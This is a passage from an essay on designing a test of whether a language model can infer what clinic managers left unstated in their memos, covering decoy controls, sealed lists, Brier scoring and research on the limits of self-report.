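1. Each manager writes a one-page memo to her director about missed appointments. She doesn't yet know that anyone will ask about her thinking, because she might then put her assumptions in the memo.
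2. As soon as she finishes, she lists what she took for granted, which options she rejected and what she plans to do next. The researchers seal the list, so that nobody can read or change it before the scoring.
3. The model reads the memo and nothing else. It makes ten proposals about what the manager left out and gives each one a probability.
4. The researchers mix these with ten *decoys*, which are proposals that the model made for another manager's memo on the same topic.
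5. The manager rates all twenty statements one at a time, without knowing which are decoys or that a model wrote them.
6. The researchers open the list, check the facts and wait to see what the clinic does.

A proposal has to be specific enough to be wrong. "She is worried about costs" is too vague because it is true of almost any manager. "By 30 June, the clinic will send reminders to one doctor's patients only" is specific enough, since it would be wrong if the clinic did nothing, sent reminders to all patients or started in July.

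A manager could keep a private motive off the list and report only whether a statement matched it, but then nobody could check her answer.

### Counting only what is specific to the author

Suppose the managers accept 60% of the proposals the model wrote for them and 45% of the decoys, which it wrote about someone else. The *author-specific gain* is the difference, 15 percentage points. Most of the 60% is therefore no evidence that the model understood anyone in particular.

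The gain depends on the choice of decoys. A manager who proposed reminders would reject most statements written for a memo about fines, so even a poor model would appear to do well. Decoys should therefore come from a memo that makes the same recommendation. They also shouldn't mention details that give them away, such as the other clinic's size.

When the model makes the same proposal for both managers, the researchers should show it once and count the answer in both sets. If they instead dropped two shared proposals from each set of ten, the gain would rise from 15 points to almost 19, because the same difference would be spread over eight statements instead of ten.

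Some managers agree with nearly everything, so the researchers should calculate each manager's gain and then average the gains. If these gains had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 12 points with 20 managers and about 5 points with 100.

To measure how much of the manager's thinking the model found, the researchers compare the ten proposals with her sealed list. If the list has eight items and the proposals match two of them, recall is 2/8, or 25%. She might still accept six of the ten, including four that aren't on her list. Those four may be things she took for granted and so didn't list, or things she found convincing only when she read them. Because the ratings don't measure recall, the researchers should report it separately. They should also report it for the decoys, which may match an item or two as well.

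Two people who don't know which proposals are decoys could decide what counts as a match, or a model could. Huang and colleagues tested the model that graded agents' work in EverydayBench. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human graders was 0.628, and the human graders' agreement with each other was 0.642. A model may be an adequate substitute, but even people often disagree about this kind of judgement.

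### A criterion for each kind of omission

A manager can accept a false statement or reject a true one, so each kind of omission needs its own criterion. The researchers set these criteria before the model reads any memos. The table shows four proposals for the manager who overlooked evening appointments.

| Kind of omission | Proposal | Correct if | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated content | She assumes that most patients who miss visits forget them | Her sealed list includes it | 0.9 | Correct |
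| Intended next step | By 30 June, the clinic will send reminders to one doctor's patients only | The clinic does so by then | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Unconsidered alternative | Evening appointments would reduce missed visits, and she has not considered them | She says "I had not thought of this and it matters", her list doesn't mention it, and experts agree that it matters | 0.5 | Correct |
| Mistaken thought | Her £40,000 includes slots that went to walk-in patients | The appointment book confirms it | 0.3 | Correct |

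The second proposal is wrong because the director cut the budget. The sealed list shows that the manager did plan a pilot, so the researchers can report separately that the model identified her plan.

Only the manager knows whether evening appointments are new to her, but she may misjudge whether they matter. Authors and other readers can also value the same comments differently. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which papers submitted to AAAI-26, an AI conference, received both human and AI reviews. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, and authors preferred them more strongly than reviewers did. Authors were divided over whether the AI reviews raised points that the human ones had missed. Responding was optional, so the survey may not represent everyone who took part.

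Experts can judge whether an idea matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, including individual points that AI models had raised. The scientists could say whether a point was right, but not whether a paper's authors had already considered it and left it out. The test therefore needs both experts and the papers' authors as judges.

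Outsiders can't replace the author in judging unstated content either. In *Social Story Frames* (2025), crowdworkers rated the plausibility of a model's inferences about people telling stories online. They gave a low rating to the inference that a conversation would prompt someone to start playing video games they owned but had never tried. Raters can catch guesses like this, which the text doesn't support, but they can't tell whether a particular author actually holds a plausible belief.

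### Scoring the probabilities

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that also suits these proposals:

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Here p is the probability that the model gave, and o is 1 if the proposal was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The four proposals in the table have penalties of 0.01, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.49, which average 0.28. A model that gave every proposal a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. Three of the four proposals were correct, but the model still scored worse than that because it gave too low a probability to its proposal about the walk-in patients and too high a probability to the one about the pilot.

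A model does best on this score by giving the probabilities it actually believes. If a proposal has a chance q of being correct, its expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. The score also rewards a model for knowing which of its guesses are good. Suppose 60% of its proposals are correct. Giving each one a probability of 0.6 earns a score of 0.24, and giving each one 0.9 earns 0.33. If the model can pick out a half that is correct 80% of the time and a half that is correct 40% of the time, and gives them those probabilities, it scores 0.20.

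A model could also score well by proposing only obvious statements, such as that the manager wants fewer missed appointments. To compare models fairly, the researchers should have each model give probabilities for the same set of statements, including those that other models proposed.

### Statements that fit anyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer showed how readily people accept statements that fit almost everyone. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book.

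On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, or 78%, and rated the sketch about 4.3 out of 5. Any student's sketch would have worked just as well as a decoy for another student, so the author-specific gain was zero. Acceptance varied a lot between statements. Thirty-eight students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. A model could therefore raise its acceptance rate just by choosing safer statements. Decoys would reveal this, because managers would accept the decoys more often too.

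One student accepted only five statements and still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5. Forer concluded that people's overall judgements mislead more than their answers about individual statements, so the managers rate each statement separately instead of saying how well the model understood them.

People can also misremember their ratings. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to write down the ratings they had given. Of the 32 students present, 16 had originally given the sketch full marks, but only 8 remembered doing so. The researchers should therefore record the managers' ratings before telling them about the decoys.

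### What authors can report about their own thinking

A sealed list is useful only if authors can say what they were thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report what caused their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

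Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked what caused their own responses tend to give a cause that seems plausible, using the same everyday theories an onlooker would. They chose situations largely because they expected people to misidentify the cause, so their studies don't show how often people do this in ordinary life. They also accepted that people know more than observers do about what they themselves are attending to, feeling and planning.

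The sealed list should therefore ask about these things, not about causes. The manager can say that she rejected a charge and plans a pilot. But if asked why she thought of text messages, she might say they are cheap, when the idea came from a message her dentist sent that morning.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never paid attention to. If the shoppers never noticed position, they had nothing to remember and had to guess. People report more reliably on thoughts they attended to, especially if asked specific questions immediately. Other critics reanalysed one related experiment and found evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

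Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between claiming to have had a thought and describing it. A person who says she broke a problem into parts may be guessing, but it is more likely that she remembers doing so if she can name the parts and they fit how she solved it. If a manager sees "evening appointments" on the rating sheet and says she had already considered them, that is weak evidence that she had. The evidence is much stronger if her sealed list says that she rejected them because the building closes at six.

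She should probably dictate her list. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people who wrote down their ideas tended to evaluate and censor them more than people who said them aloud.

People can misreport their thoughts even when asked immediately. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) studied 24 students. When the students solved a problem silently and described their thoughts straight afterwards, they forgot or invented a substantial amount on all four kinds of problem tested. The researchers judged this by comparing these descriptions with what students said when they thought aloud while working.

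Thinking aloud had its own drawback, since it changed how well students did on two of the four kinds of task. It raised their accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered their accuracy at adding three-digit numbers in their heads by 14 points. It had no clear effect on anagrams or picture puzzles. These results are compatible with the tiny average effect that Fox, Ericsson and Best found, because opposite effects on different tasks can cancel out.

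Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check such reports by experiment instead of relying on a theory of when they are valid. In the clinic test, a quarter of the managers could be recorded thinking aloud as they write. The researchers could then check how much of what those managers said appears on their lists, and whether their memos differ from the other managers' memos. Drafts and keystroke logs would also help check which options the managers rejected.

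Even a good list of a paper's influences may have little in common with its text. Pandey and colleagues took the works that researchers said had shaped their papers and used a classifier to check whether the papers described building on them. Among the works whose citation text was available, the classifier identified only 7.6%. The researchers may have misremembered, or their papers may have given no sign of these influences, in which case a model that reads only the text can do little to infer them.

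Nisbett and Wilson suggested a way to detect reports that come from everyday theories. Researchers studying stockbrokers, for example, could ask each broker both how they weigh the evidence and how a broker in the next office does. In the clinic test, each manager could also list what a typical manager would assume when proposing reminders. If the two lists are nearly the same, her own list may describe what managers are supposed to think, and a model could match it without inferring anything about her.

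### Ideas that come from the model

An author can get a thought from a proposal and then believe she had it all along. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Before giving this hint, Maier showed some of them a useless one by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and the real one had not.

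The managers seal their lists before they see any proposals, so the model can't raise recall by persuading them. Its proposals can sway the ratings, but convincing decoys can too, so comparing the two removes much of this effect from the gain. Some will remain if proposals that fit the memo are easier to believe. The researchers can check for this by counting how many accepted statements are missing from the sealed lists. A large number would suggest that the lists are incomplete or that the managers are adopting ideas from the rating sheet.

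Showing a manager a proposal can also make it come true. A manager who had no plans for a pilot might read that she was going to run one and decide to do it. To measure this effect, the researchers could show a random half of the managers the proposals about next steps only after the deadlines have passed. If 30% of the managers who saw a proposed step in advance took it, compared with 20% of those who didn't, the proposals probably caused some of the steps, and the fair figure for scoring the model is 20%.

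### Leaked answers

A model that has already seen the answer doesn't have to infer it. The memo's file may reveal the answer through comments, deleted sentences or a filename such as "pilot_plan_v2", so the researchers should give the model plain text. They should also cut off its internet access and use memos written after its training ended. The people who run the model shouldn't be able to open the sealed lists.

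To prove that nobody has edited a list, the researchers can publish a *hash* of it, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one word would change the code, and for a list of this length, the code reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the researchers add a long random string to each list before calculating its code, nobody can test guesses against the code.

A test also becomes less useful once people have used it. If the company behind a model stores the memos and the managers' answers, that could lead to the "training away" Hu and colleagues describe. Each round of the clinic test therefore needs new managers, or at least new memos and a different topic.

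### Topic knowledge and human readers

The decoys don't fully show what the model could do without reading the memo, because they are guesses aimed at someone else. Managers may reject them more often than they would reject good guesses about managers in general. The researchers should therefore also give the model only the topic, "a clinic manager proposes text-message reminders", and ask for ten proposals.

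Suppose managers accept 52% of these. The model's gain over the decoys is still 15 points, but reading the memo has added only 8 points to what it could achieve from the topic alone. If the figure were 60%, reading the memo would have added nothing to its acceptance rate, even though the gain over the decoys showed that the model had fitted its proposals to individual managers to some extent. A model that makes specific guesses can lose as many points from wrong ones as it gains from right ones, so the researchers should report both comparisons.

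People can do the same task under the same rules. The table shows invented results for three groups of readers, each with its own decoys.

| Reader | Own proposals accepted | Decoys accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| People who have never worked in a clinic | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Managers of other clinics | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| Colleagues of the author | 76% | 46% | 30 points |

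The first group shows what an ordinary reader can infer, and the second shows how much experience helps. One of the scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but human reviews contained points that only years of experience could bring. The answers from managers of other clinics would show whether experience makes a similar difference here.

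The manager's colleagues have more information than the memo gives, so their result isn't a fair target for the model, but it shows how much anyone can find out about what she left unsaid. If even they gained only 15 points, the model's result would look much better. Colleagues should mark anything the manager has told them directly, since repeating her plan for a pilot doesn't require inference.

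If the manager's colleagues gain 30 points and the model gains 15, the researchers can test whether the model does worse because it lacks information about her. They can give it five of her earlier memos and, in a separate run, five by another manager who writes about similar problems, much as Pandey et al. did with researchers' publication histories. If the model's gain rises to 25 points with her memos and stays at 15 with the other manager's, the model can use evidence about her when it has some. If the gain stays at 15 with both, either her earlier memos contain little of what her colleagues know or the model can't use it. Giving the same five memos to managers of other clinics would help show which.
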